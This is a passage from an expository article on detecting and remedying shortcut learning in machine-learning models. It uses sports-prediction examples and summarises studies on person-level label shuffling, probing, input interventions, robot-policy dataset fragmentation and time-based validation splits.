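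*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a response to that paper, objects that a split by person is not always a valid substitute. Such a split can break the usual assumption that training and test data are alike, because if people vary greatly, the person in the test set may resemble nobody in the training set. The model could then fail because it had too few examples to learn from, even if it had not learned to recognise anyone.

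The objection applies to seasons too. A model trained on one season may do badly on the next because one season was too little data, and the result would look the same as if the model had relied on a shortcut that stopped working.

### A harder season or an outdated rule

A model may also score lower on a new season because the game has changed or because that season is harder for any model to predict.

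A researcher can check whether the new season is harder by training a second model on part of it and testing both models on the rest. Suppose the old model scores 80% on other games from its own season and 65% on the new one. If the second model also scores about 65%, the new season is probably harder. If the second model scores 79%, the old model has transferred badly.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, uses a version of this comparison. One task is to classify buildings and land in satellite images into 62 categories. A model trained on images from before 2013 was right 32.3% of the time on images from 2016 onwards, in the world region where it did worst. A model trained on a mixture of old and new images scored 48.6% on the same measure, so the newer images were not too hard for this kind of model. The gap of 16.3 points is probably larger than usual,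 because *WILDS* selected datasets with large drops in performance.

Neither comparison separates a shortcut from a real change in the world. The old satellite model may have relied on accidental features of the older images, or the buildings may have changed. The second model may also have learned shortcuts. If it trains and tests on the same new season, it can recognise that season's teams, which makes the gap look larger.

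The researcher can also train a third model on the same number of games as the old model, but spread over several earlier seasons, with none from the new one. If the third model scores 77% on the new season, the earlier data contained a rule that still works, and the old model, trained on one season, missed it. This would be good evidence of a period shortcut. If the third model also scores 65%, a real change is more likely, although all the earlier seasons might share the same shortcut.

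Another approach is to keep the test data fixed and vary the training cutoff date. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) did this for a range of prediction tasks and found that performance generally declined over time, which it interprets as concept drift. The exception was a Formula 1 task about drivers' positions, probably because its dataset was small. Using the same test data rules out differences in difficulty between test periods. However, a model with a later cutoff usually has more data as well as newer data, and both can help.

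Researchers can also divide the rise in error into two parts. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this standard formula:

rise in error = (old error rates on the new mix − old error rates on the old mix) + (new error rates on the new mix − old error rates on the new mix)

The "mix" is how often each kind of input occurs. The first part is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of a change in the outcomes of similar inputs.

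Suppose a model predicts whether basketball shots will go in:

| | Old season | New season |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shots from close range | 70% | 50% |
| Share of shots from long range | 30% | 50% |
| Error on close shots | 10% | 10% |
| Error on long shots | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error | 16% | 25% |

If only the mix had changed and the error rates had stayed the same, the error would have been 20%. The increase in long shots therefore accounts for 4 points of the 9-point rise, and the other 5 come from long shots becoming harder to predict.

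A shortcut can contribute to either part. In the watermark experiment, the watermark didn't affect whether an image showed a dog, so only the mix of inputs changed when the watermarks became evenly distributed. If the true cause is missing from the inputs, the failure can appear in the other part. For example, if the inputs don't include who the coach is, the same movements may lead to different results after the coach leaves.

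The calculation also needs old examples that resemble the new ones. If a player played only for the Warriors in the old data, we can't calculate an old error rate for that player on another team. This is the aliasing problem again, and no formula can solve it.

Singh and colleagues add a search for groups that lost much more accuracy than average, since an overall score can hide these losses. In sport, players who changed teams would be an obvious group to check. The method then lists inputs that might explain the loss. An input stays on the list unless there is enough evidence to reject it, so a small dataset can leave many inputs on the list that don't explain the loss.

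### Shuffling labels between people

The dispute over splitting by person led to a more direct test of whether a classifier can succeed by recognising people. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, shuffle the diagnoses between people but keep each person's recordings together. Everyone gets one diagnosis, which may be wrong, and it is the same on all of that person's recordings. The test then has four steps:

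1. Split the recordings at random, so that each person appears in both training and test data.
2. Train a new classifier on the shuffled diagnoses and score it against the shuffled diagnoses in the test data.
3. Repeat this many times with different shuffles.
4. Compare these scores with the score from the real diagnoses.

Shuffling the labels removes the link between the recordings and the disease, but a classifier can still learn that a particular voice goes with the label "patient". If recognising people doesn't help the classifier, its scores on the shuffled labels should centre on chance.

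There are six ways to label two of the four walkers as patients and two as healthy. A classifier that matches walking speeds gets 100% in all six, because each person's test recordings have the same label as their training recordings. The score is no higher with the real diagnoses than with arbitrary ones, so it is no evidence that the classifier can recognise Parkinson's disease.

The labels need to be shuffled by person. If each recording received a random label, recordings of the same person would have conflicting labels and accuracy would fall to about 50%. The 100% score on the real labels would then look like evidence that the model detects the disease, when the model was recognising people.

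Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to smartphone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men of similar ages without it. Each man had made at least 100 recordings. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the classifiers ranked patients above healthy people, where guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.952 using recordings of the men's voices and their real diagnoses. With shuffled diagnoses, the median AUC was 0.954, and 58% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real diagnoses. The classifier appears to have distinguished the men from one another and learned almost nothing about the disease. It could not detect the disease when the researchers tested it on people whose recordings were all left out of training.

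A second task, in which the men tapped on the screen, gave a different result. Classifiers could again recognise people, but only 1.4% of shuffles matched the real score. The tapping data therefore contained a difference between the two groups as well as each man's habits.

Too little training data could explain a low score on new people, as the objection to splitting by person holds, but it could not explain an AUC of 0.954 for made-up diagnoses. The objection was still partly right. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs that the tapping classifier had too few people to learn from, and its performance on new people improved when they added more.

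Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues later found the same problem in two other Parkinson's datasets (*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, 2019). In the smartphone data, the shuffled scores fell as the number of people rose, because it is harder to tell 240 people apart than 22.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports a recognition test and a shuffling test. In the first, classifiers identified individual children from their movements with 100% accuracy. In the second, shuffling the diagnoses by child confirmed that recognising children could raise the diagnostic score.

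A high score on shuffled diagnoses shows how well a classifier can do using identity alone, but not how much of the score on real diagnoses came from identity. A classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses has nothing else to learn from, whereas one trained on real diagnoses might rely on the disease. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real score would therefore not measure how much the classifier learned about the disease.

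The disease can also raise the shuffled scores slightly. In one simulation, people differed only by whether they had the disease, and the shuffled median was still 0.55. Some shuffles give most of the real patients the same label by chance, and a classifier can then use the disease to predict the made-up labels. A score slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that individuals are recognisable.

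If a classifier does clearly better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones, something distinguishes the groups, but it may not be the disease. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of a medical imaging technique, warns that a device can change over time through wear, software updates or maintenance. If researchers record all the patients before the healthy people, the recording date will match the real diagnoses but not most of the shuffled ones. A classifier that has learned the date would then look as if it had learned the disease.

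To test for a date shortcut, researchers would need to shuffle labels between recording periods. Li and colleagues effectively did this when they gave each block of EEG an arbitrary label. The test is useless with only two periods, one for each diagnosis, because swapping the two labels leaves the problem unchanged.

The test also requires each person or group to have a single label. A researcher could use it on a model that predicts from short clips whether a basketball team will reach the play-offs. The researcher would shuffle the play-off results among the 30 teams, so that all of a team's clips still share one label. A high score would show that the model could succeed by recognising teams. The test doesn't work for baller2vec because it predicts each player's next movement, which changes from moment to moment. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that more restricted kinds of shuffling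 might work when a person's labels vary, but don't develop them.

### Probing for the team

Probes are easier to apply to sports models because they don't depend on what the model predicts. A researcher can train one on the model's inputs as well as its internal representation.

Broermann and colleagues did this for H-VAEP, their handball model. H-VAEP estimates the chance that the team with the ball will score within the next ten actions, and the chance that it will concede. It uses these estimates to value each pass, dribble or shot:

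value = change in chance of scoring − change in chance of conceding

The model bases its estimates on the last few actions and the state of the game. A longer sequence gives it more context but also reveals more of the team's style. Broermann and colleagues trained a probe to identify the team from these sequences, using games from the 2021/22 season and holding out a fifth of them for testing. The probe's AUC was 0.608 with one action, 0.664 with three and 0.698 with six. This AUC measures how well the probe ranks a team's own sequences above those of other teams, averaged over teams.

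The leakage did not hurt forecasting. Models trained on 2021/22 predicted scoring in 2022/23 with an AUC of 0.79990 when they used six actions and 0.79582 when they used three. Broermann and colleagues still chose three actions because they wanted to value the action itself, not the team that performed it.

Suppose a slow sideways pass is typical of a strong team, and a model that recognises this pattern raises its estimate of the chance of scoring from 17% to 19%. The new estimate may be a better forecast, because strong teams do score more, but the passer gets 0.02 of credit for a pass that achieved nothing. If the model had already recognised the team before the pass, the team's strength would have raised the estimates both before and after it, and mostly cancelled out of the credit.

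Ratings of players who changed clubs would be more informative about whether a model gives players undeserved credit for being on a strong team. Testing on the next season would not reveal this, since strong teams often stay strong. Stable ratings would not reveal it either. H-VAEP's player ratings had a correlation of at least 0.96 from one season to the next, as we would expect if they measured lasting skill, but a player who stays at a strong club would also keep any undeserved credit.

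The probe used the model's inputs, so it shows only what a model could learn from them, not what H-VAEP learned. It was also tested within one season, and the teams might be harder to recognise a year later. Some of what identifies a team, such as frequent fast breaks, is also relevant to whether it will score.

The information a probe can read from a model may differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects changed the network's answer, even though a probe found little information about the count in those parts. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the same parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

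*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* similarly found that how strongly a medical model encoded an attribute such as age poorly predicted how much it used that attribute. The researchers instead trained several models, discouraging each to a different degree from encoding the attribute, and checked whether the fairness of the predictions changed with the encoding. A sports researcher could do the same with team identity and check whether predictions for transferred players improve as the models encode team identity less strongly.

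Researchers can also remove information from a trained model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 method for this called amnesic probing. To remove information about the team, a researcher would train a simple probe to identify the team, delete the directions in the representation that the probe used, and repeat these steps until a new probe fails. The researcher would then measure how much the model's predictions change.

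Deleting any directions from a representation can hurt performance, so the researcher also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. If deleting the team directions does much more harm, the model probably used them, but they might also carry information about tactics that the model legitimately needs. A small difference doesn't show that the model ignored the team, because *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for detecting shortcuts in medical images, notes that traces of an attribute can survive this kind of removal.

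### Changing one factor at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a factor is to change only that factor in the input and see whether the predictions change, but changing one factor without changing others is difficult.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, studied detectors that distinguish human from synthetic speech. In a widely used dataset from 2019, silences differ between the human and synthetic recordings. A detector can therefore do well by using these silences, although they have nothing to do with whether a voice is human.

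Their framework distinguishes three influences on a recording:

- Traces of the synthesis itself, which a detector should learn.
- Habits of the particular software that produced the recording, such as how much silence it leaves. These can become shortcuts.
- Conditions unrelated to whether the voice is human, such as compression by a phone network.

Rubio and colleagues say a detector has a shortcut if a software habit correlates with the answer in the training data and the detector's internal representation also responds to that habit. The training data can confirm the correlation, but testing the representation requires an experiment on the detector. The researchers expect almost every detector to get worse when the unrelated conditions change, whereas changing the silences should most harm the detectors that rely on silence.

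The researchers tested this by adding four seconds of silence to recordings. The table compares two detectors trained on the 2019 data, one with noise added to the training recordings and the other with a wider range of alterations, including trimmed silences. The cost combines missed fakes and false alarms, so lower is better. The costs after silence was added are approximate, calculated from the published percentage changes.

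| Training | Original cost | Silence added at the start | Silence added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed silences and other changes | 0.203 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The first detector's cost rose more than 40-fold in both cases, while the second detector's cost fell slightly. The ratio is so large partly because the original cost was close to zero. The first detector went from much better than the second to slightly worse, so silence may have accounted for most of its advantage.

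Rubio and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested recordings compressed for a mobile phone network. The first detector's cost rose by 81% and the second's by 68%. They expected a general shift to cause similar losses in both detectors, but similar losses don't rule out a shortcut, because models trained on the same data may all have learned the same one. If every basketball model trained on 2015–16 relied on line-ups, all of them would get worse after the trades.

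Some of their other changes gave ambiguous results. Removing all sound below 2 kHz made every detector perform much worse, probably because it also removed real traces of synthesis. Adding four seconds of silence leaves those traces in the recording, but the detectors may have failed partly because the silence was much longer than any in the training data. The detectors also process only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the start could have displaced most of the speech. Silence at the end doesn't displace speech, so that result is more convincing.

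Researchers can avoid artificial edits by choosing real examples with and without the suspected cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In one set of training data, clips of the target sound also contained another sound, such as laughter with applause. In the other set, they did not. The score averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier got right:

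| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with the second sound: tested with it / without it | Trained without the second sound: tested with it / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 |

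Four of the classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse when it was absent. The dog classifier did not, although every dog sound in its training data came with a clock sound. A model therefore won't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in its training data.

The clips with and without the second sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier than the other. The classifiers trained without that sound help check for this. For birds, the classifier that had never trained on windy bird clips scored 0.083 higher on them, so they seem to have been easier, which could explain nearly half of the other classifier's 0.176 drop. For liquid, the classifier trained without speech scored the same on both tests, so the other classifier's 0.268 drop is much better evidence of a shortcut. These figures are imprecise because each class had only 50 test clips.

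### Swapping players without creating impossible teams

In sport, the obvious change, giving the model a different player's name, easily creates combinations that could never occur, as in Alcorn and Nguyen's random swaps. Such inputs are unfamiliar, so a model can make bad predictions from them even if it doesn't rely on the team.

More careful swaps would change fewer things at once:

1. Replace a player's name with that of a teammate in the same position. The player changes but the team does not.
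2. Replace it with the name of a player from another team who has the same position and a similar style. This changes the team while keeping the player's own characteristics as similar as possible.
3. Replace all five names with another team's line-up, matched by position. This avoids mixing players from different teams, but the movements still come from the original team.

If swapping the embeddings of teammates does little harm to predictions and swapping those of similar players on different teams does much more, the embeddings probably contain information about the team that affects predictions. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the researcher matched the players. A measure of style from the same season might also reflect the team.

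Researchers should also predict how the model's output will shift before they edit the input. If a model associates a name with the 2015–16 Warriors, putting that name on another team's guard should make it predict more movement towards the three-point line. A shift in that direction would be better evidence of the association than a general rise in error, which any confusing input could cause. It would not show whether the model was wrong to make the association, since the named player might move that way on any team.

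Real transfers never produce impossible combinations. They are rarer than artificial swaps, and a player's role often changes with the move. But a prediction about a player on a new team can be checked against what happened, whereas an artificial swap has no correct answer.

### Which test to use first

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on a held-out season | The model does worse on that season | Whether the cause is a shortcut, a real change, a harder season or too little data |
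| Better score from a model trained on the new season | The old model's rules transfer badly | Whether those rules were ever more than accidental |
| High score with labels shuffled by person or team | Identity alone can produce a high score with this split | How much the original model relies on identity |
| Successful probe for the team | Information about the team is available | Whether the model uses it |
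| Predictions change when the input is edited | The model responds to the edit | Whether the edit changed only the suspected factor |

A split that matches the intended use is a sensible first test because it gives the most relevant score and requires no new method. For a model that forecasts next week's games, this means testing on later games with the current line-ups. If the score does not drop, the model may be good enough for that purpose even if it recognises teams. If the score drops, the next step is to train a second model on the new period. Shuffling labels is worthwhile whenever each person or team has only one label, particularly if earlier results came from a random split.

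Probes are most useful for choosing what to investigate next. For example, if a probe can identify the team but not the coach, swapping teams is a reasonable first experiment. Such experiments matter most for models like H-VAEP, where nobody can look up the true value of a pass and a good forecast doesn't show that the model credited the right player.

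## Remedy: data from more periods

If a model relies on the peculiarities of one period, an obvious remedy is to train it on several. Whether this works depends on what changes between them. Suppose the original data cover a single season in which nobody changed team. Different kinds of extra data would help in different ways:

- More games from the same season make each player's average more precise, but every player still appears with only one team.
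- Another season with the same line-ups also shows how the league changes from year to year. It doesn't show what any player would do elsewhere.
- Another season in which some players have changed teams shows the same player in different circumstances, which can separate the player from the team.

In the additive model, two teams with 15 players each have 32 unknown effects, one per player and one per team. If nobody moves, the data supply only 30 totals, each a player effect plus a team effect. Ten more seasons of the same line-ups would supply the same 30. One transfer adds a 31st, which is enough to predict other transfers, as in the earlier two-team example. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, because raising both team effects and lowering every player effect by the same amount changes no prediction. A season with entirely new squads wouldn't help, because it would add 30 unknown player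 effects along with its 30 totals.

Alcorn and Nguyen predicted, but did not test, that names would help baller2vec more with several seasons of data. Whether they are right depends partly on how many players change teams or coaches.

### Robot datasets with little in common

Robotics researchers can test this idea directly, because they control which conditions occur together. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models that control a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. Many such models train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings divided into sub-datasets, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three of these models tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The can task appears in only one sub-dataset, and the spoon task in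 another. The models had apparently learned to choose a task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

To measure how varied the data were, Xing and colleagues used existing networks to turn each image into an embedding. They defined the similarity of two embeddings u and v as exp(−t‖u − v‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The number t sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then calculated:

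diversity = 1 / average similarity within a sub-dataset

disparity = 1 / average similarity between different sub-datasets

A collection is fragmented if its disparity is high compared with its diversity. Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets and found that each was far less diverse than standard image collections and that the sub-datasets barely overlapped with one another.

Xing and colleagues then calculated how strongly fragmentation ties a relevant factor, such as the object to pick up, to an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. They considered two sub-datasets of equal size and assumed that object and viewpoint vary independently within each. The reasoning goes as follows:

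1. If the sub-datasets share no viewpoints, the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from.
2. If they share no objects either, knowing the sub-dataset rules out all the objects in the other one. The viewpoint therefore provides one bit of information about the object, the answer to one yes-or-no question.
3. Dividing this bit by the average entropy of the two factors, a measure of how much they vary, gives the strength of the link:

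link = 4 / (4 + C)

C is the sum of the entropies of object and viewpoint within each sub-dataset, in bits. With one object and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the two factors are perfectly aliased. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link is 1/3, but the viewpoint still determines the sub-dataset. More variety makes the shortcut a smaller part of what there is to learn but doesn't remove it.

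Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it. Xing and colleagues give this upper limit:

link ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

S ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how much of the data involves objects and viewpoints that occur in both sub-datasets. If all of them do, the limit is zero, which is too optimistic when their proportions differ. Suppose 90% of the recordings in one sub-dataset show a cup and 90% use the left camera, while both figures are 10% in the other. Every object and camera occurs in both, so S is 4. Yet 82% of all left-camera recordings show the cup, so a model could still use the camera as a clue to the object.

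### Linking the sub-datasets

Xing and colleagues tested the theory in simulation by giving each of two sub-datasets its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions. They then evaluated three models with the pairings swapped. Making each sub-dataset more diverse, or bringing the two closer together, reduced the models' reliance on viewpoint and raised their success rates from zero. However, adding object positions didn't reduce the shortcut in a model without language input.

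They also trained a model to control a real robot arm. Each of the two sub-datasets paired a different instruction with a different camera. When the test swapped these pairings, the model often chose its action based on the camera view and ignored the instruction. The researchers tried two remedies: demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras, and artificial images showing each original scene from the other viewpoint. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how much the robot relied on the camera.

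| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sub-datasets | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Demonstrations with the third object worked as a bridge. They showed the robot that the camera doesn't determine the task, although it still never saw either original object from the unfamiliar camera. The comparison didn't include a dataset with the same number of extra demonstrations but no bridge, so the larger amount of data may also have contributed.

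More variety hurt performance when it created new pairings. In another simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and one model's success rate in the swapped test dropped to zero.

### From robots to seasons

A player who appears for two teams is like an object filmed by two cameras. The robot results therefore suggest that a few transfers could improve predictions even for players who never moved, because the model could learn from them that players and teams can vary separately.

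However, the theory assumes that the relevant and irrelevant factors are independent within each sub-dataset. In a season they are closely tied, because most players appear with only one team. Each team's season is more like its own sub-dataset, and adding seasons with new but equally fixed line-ups resembles the experiment with ten viewpoints. Researchers also can't arrange player transfers the way they can arrange objects and cameras.

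Adding a source of data can even create a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital or two, then tested them on both. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons, and in 51% when the number of training images stayed the same. Pneumonia was present in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so combining them made the hospital a clue to the disease.

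Seasons can differ in the same way. If a model learns to predict football results from several ordinary seasons and the Bundesliga matches played without spectators in spring 2020, when home teams won less often, it can gain accuracy by recognising the matches without spectators from their style of play. It might then underrate home teams in a later season with a similar style.

### When older data mislead

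The robot study also assumes that the correct movement for a given instruction is the same in every sub-dataset. But the relation between inputs and outcomes can change over time, so a model may learn something from older examples that is no longer true.

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 periods with 5,000 examples each. Every example had 19 inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. They tested logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the latest period as they extended its training data further into the past.

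- When nothing changed over time, accuracy rose slightly at first and then levelled off.
- When only the inputs changed, accuracy stayed about the same.
- When the relation between inputs and outcome changed, accuracy was stable at first but then declined steadily.
- When both changed, accuracy also declined, though less.

The gains probably levelled off so quickly because 5,000 examples are plenty for a model with 19 inputs. The decline occurred because each input's effect changed at a constant rate from its starting value to its final value. A model trained on only the period before the test is one period out of date, whereas one trained on all 49 earlier periods learns roughly their average, which is 25 periods out of date, or about half of the total change.

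The simulation contained no confound like a player who always appears with the same team. It therefore shows the harm old data can do, but not the benefit of using old data to separate two causes.

Yao and colleagues then studied 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in one US state between 2010 and 2021. For each college, they predicted which of the 2021 entrants would return the following autumn. They first trained on the students who had entered most recently before 2021, then added older entrants one year at a time. As they added older data, accuracy stayed roughly flat, improved modestly, or rose and then fell, depending on the college.

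The researchers also estimated how much the relation between student records and outcomes had changed, after allowing for changes in the records themselves. This estimate had no significant association with accuracy across all the training sets, but among the largest third, bigger changes were associated with lower accuracy (coefficient −0.54, p = 0.003). This fits the idea that outdated patterns matter more once a model has enough data. The evidence is limited, though, because longer windows contained more students as well as students from earlier years, and all the results come from one test year, during the pandemic.

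### Ten years of tweets and nine seasons of football

Two other studies compare short and long training periods directly and reach opposite results. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022 and trained language models to detect hate speech. LLaMA-3 scored a macro-F1 of 79.0 out of 100 when trained on all ten years, while versions trained and tested on a single year scored 63.5 overall. The gap was 22.6 points for tweets from 2013 and 11.0 points for tweets from 2022.

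The all-years model was trained on about 8,000 tweets, and each single-year model on about 800. Another LLaMA-3 model, trained on an earlier collection of up to 7,000 tweets from 2020 to 2023, scored 74.8 on the same test, only 4.2 points below the all-years model. This suggests that dataset size explains much of the original 15.5-point gap. The comparison is rough because people also labelled the two collections differently.

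The earlier model did worse than the all-years model on tweets from 2013 (57.9 against 64.0) but better on those from 2021 (90.9 against 86.6). Covering more years seems to have helped most with the years the other data left out. Bokaei and colleagues split each year's tweets at random, so the study doesn't show whether training on ten years of data would help with tweets from an eleventh year.

González Soffner and Leonelli (2024), in *An analysis of factors impacting team strengths in the Australian Football League*, did test on later seasons. Their simplest model gives each team a fixed strength s over the whole training period:

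chance that team A beats team B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A second version adds an advantage for the home team. The table averages the results over 2019 to 2023, the five test seasons that have results for all four lengths of training data.

| Seasons of training data | Accuracy, team strengths only | Accuracy with home advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 60.5% |
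| 4 | 58.2% | 60.1% |

Longer periods supplied more games but still gave slightly worse predictions, so too few games can't explain the decline. The differences are small, since three percentage points amount to about 30 games over the five seasons. For 2023, three seasons of data gave better predictions than one.

Fitting a model to many seasons can hide changes in a team's strength. The model gave the Brisbane Lions a 15% chance of beating Port Adelaide, an average team in 2018, based on the Lions' results that year, and a 67% chance based on their 2019 results. A model fitted to all nine seasons from 2015 to 2023 rated the Lions as close to average, although they were weak in some years and strong in others.

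This model does not separate the effects of players from those of their teams, so transfers do not improve it. A model of individual players could benefit from the same older seasons.

### Training on all periods together

The order of training can matter even when the data are the same. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, trained a network to recognise images that contained both a sphere and a small cube. The images came in three batches, each with its own shortcut. In the first batch, a blue object appeared in every image that fit this description and in no others. The shortcut was a metal object in the second batch and a large object in the third.

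Busch and colleagues made two versions of the data. In the first, each cue also appeared in the other batches, where it was unreliable. In the second, it appeared only in its own batch. The table shows accuracy on new images in which none of the cues was reliable, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Cues also appear in other batches | Cues appear only in their own batch |
|---|---|---|
| One batch after another | 50.0% | 48.1% |
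| Adding each new batch to the earlier ones | 72.6% | 49.9% |
| All three batches together | 95.7% | 50.0% |

With cues that appeared in every batch, training the network on all the batches together brought it close to the 97.0% it reached on data without shortcuts. When the batches were added gradually, the network had the same data by the end, but it had already learned the first shortcut and only partly recovered. A second type of model, which first identifies the properties of each object, scored about the same either way (69.9% and 70.8%), so order doesn't affect every model this way.

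These images were artificial, but sports analysts face a similar choice when a new season ends. They can continue training last year's model or train a new one on all seasons together. Continuing takes less compute, but the old model may keep a shortcut that a new one would not have learned.

Training on all the batches together failed when each cue appeared in only one batch, because the rule "blue, metal or large" fitted every training image. A model trained on several seasons could likewise learn a separate shortcut for each season. A second season can expose a shortcut only if the same cue appears there with a different meaning. For example, frequent long-range shooting suggested the Warriors in 2015–16 but could have indicated any team by 2025.

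### How far back to go

The best length of history depends on how noisy each period is and how fast things change. Suppose an analyst predicts next season's average scoring from the mean of the last k seasons. Scoring rises by 0.5 each season, and random error in one season's figure has a variance of 4. The expected squared error in estimating next season's true average is

(0.5 × (k + 1)/2)² + 4/k

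The first term comes from using old data and the second from having too little data. Their sum is 4.25 for one season, 2.33 for three and 3.05 for five, so three seasons are best. With ten times as many games per season, the variance falls to 0.4 and the latest season alone is best. Analysts with plenty of recent data therefore have less reason to use old data, at least if they only need a forecast.

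*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version for changes that are random and have no steady trend. When sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all the examples with equal weight. When changes between periods dominate, it can be best to give most of the weight to the latest period, or to reduce the weight of older periods gradually. Analysts rarely know in advance which case applies, as *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) also stresses.

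Comparing models trained on different periods of past data can show whether older data helps. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) compared models trained on all earlier data with models trained on only the last four periods, testing both on later periods. It also included models trained on a random sample of the full history, equal in size to the recent data, to separate the effect of the data's age from that of its size. Training on the full history worked best for many of the medical datasets, but recent data worked better for others.

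For separating players from their circumstances, adding periods should help when:

- many players appear in more than one period, and some change teams or coaches;
- the players who move are spread over enough teams to connect most of the league;
- the relation the model needs to learn has stayed much the same;
- the model trains on all the periods together.

Data from older periods mostly adds outdated patterns when few current players appear in it, when new rules or tactics have changed what the inputs mean, or when the model treats as fixed something that has changed, such as the strength of the Brisbane Lions. It can also add new shortcuts if outcomes differ between periods and the model can infer the date from the inputs.

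These conditions can conflict. A longer history contains more transfers, but players age and teams change over the same years. If two teams have both changed coaches since 2016, a transfer between them that year helps much less in separating the effects of their current players from those of their current systems.

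## Remedy: using held-out periods to train and choose models

Testing a basketball model on a later season can reveal that it relies on line-ups, but the test does not change the model. Researchers can use held-out periods to choose between models, or add a penalty for differences between periods to the training objective.

### Choosing between models

Researchers usually choose the type and size of a model and decide when to stop training by comparing the options on *validation data*, which they keep out of training. They save separate test data for the final score. If the validation data come from the same season as the training data, a model that recognises teams will score well, and the researchers may choose it over one that would do better the next season.

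In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) showed that the way data is split can change which model looks best. They collected eight datasets typical of industry, with tasks such as predicting delivery times, house prices and loan defaults. They compared four types of model on time-based and random splits of the same size, and found that the ranking of the models and the gaps between them changed. On six of the datasets, the decision-tree method XGBoost had a smaller advantage over neural networks when the test data came from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit similarities between nearby dates in a random split, but they did not test this.

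Many older datasets don't allow a time-based comparison. Of 100 datasets in earlier benchmarks, Rubachev and colleagues judged that 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them.

### Where to put the validation data

*TabReD* used the latest data before the test period for validation. This seems sensible, because those data should resemble the test period most, but it also keeps the most relevant examples out of training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared this split with two alternatives on the same eight tasks. Suppose a company has ten months of data and will use its model in months 11 and 12:

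| Split | Months 1–2 | Months 3–8 | Months 9–10 | Months 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TabReD* | Train | Train | Validate | Test |
| Random | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Test |
| Cai and Ye | Validate | Train | Train | Test |

In the *TabReD* split, the training data ends two months before the test period. In Cai and Ye's split, the training data runs right up to the test period and the validation data is the oldest, so the validation and test periods both border the training period.

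Cai and Ye's split improved scores by an average of 2.18% over the *TabReD* split across 11 types of model, and the random split improved them by 2.17%. To find out why, Cai and Ye tested three of the models further. Closing the gap before the test period, with the same validation data, raised scores by 1.62 points. Making the gap between training and validation data closer to the gap between training and test data raised them by 0.59 points. Moving the validation data from after the training period to before it lowered them by 0.91 points, so using newer training data improved scores more than placing the validation data after the training period did.

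The gains varied widely between tasks. A plain neural network gained 3.5% on average from Cai and Ye's split, but more than half of that came from predicting loan defaults, where its AUC rose from 0.473 to 0.551, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

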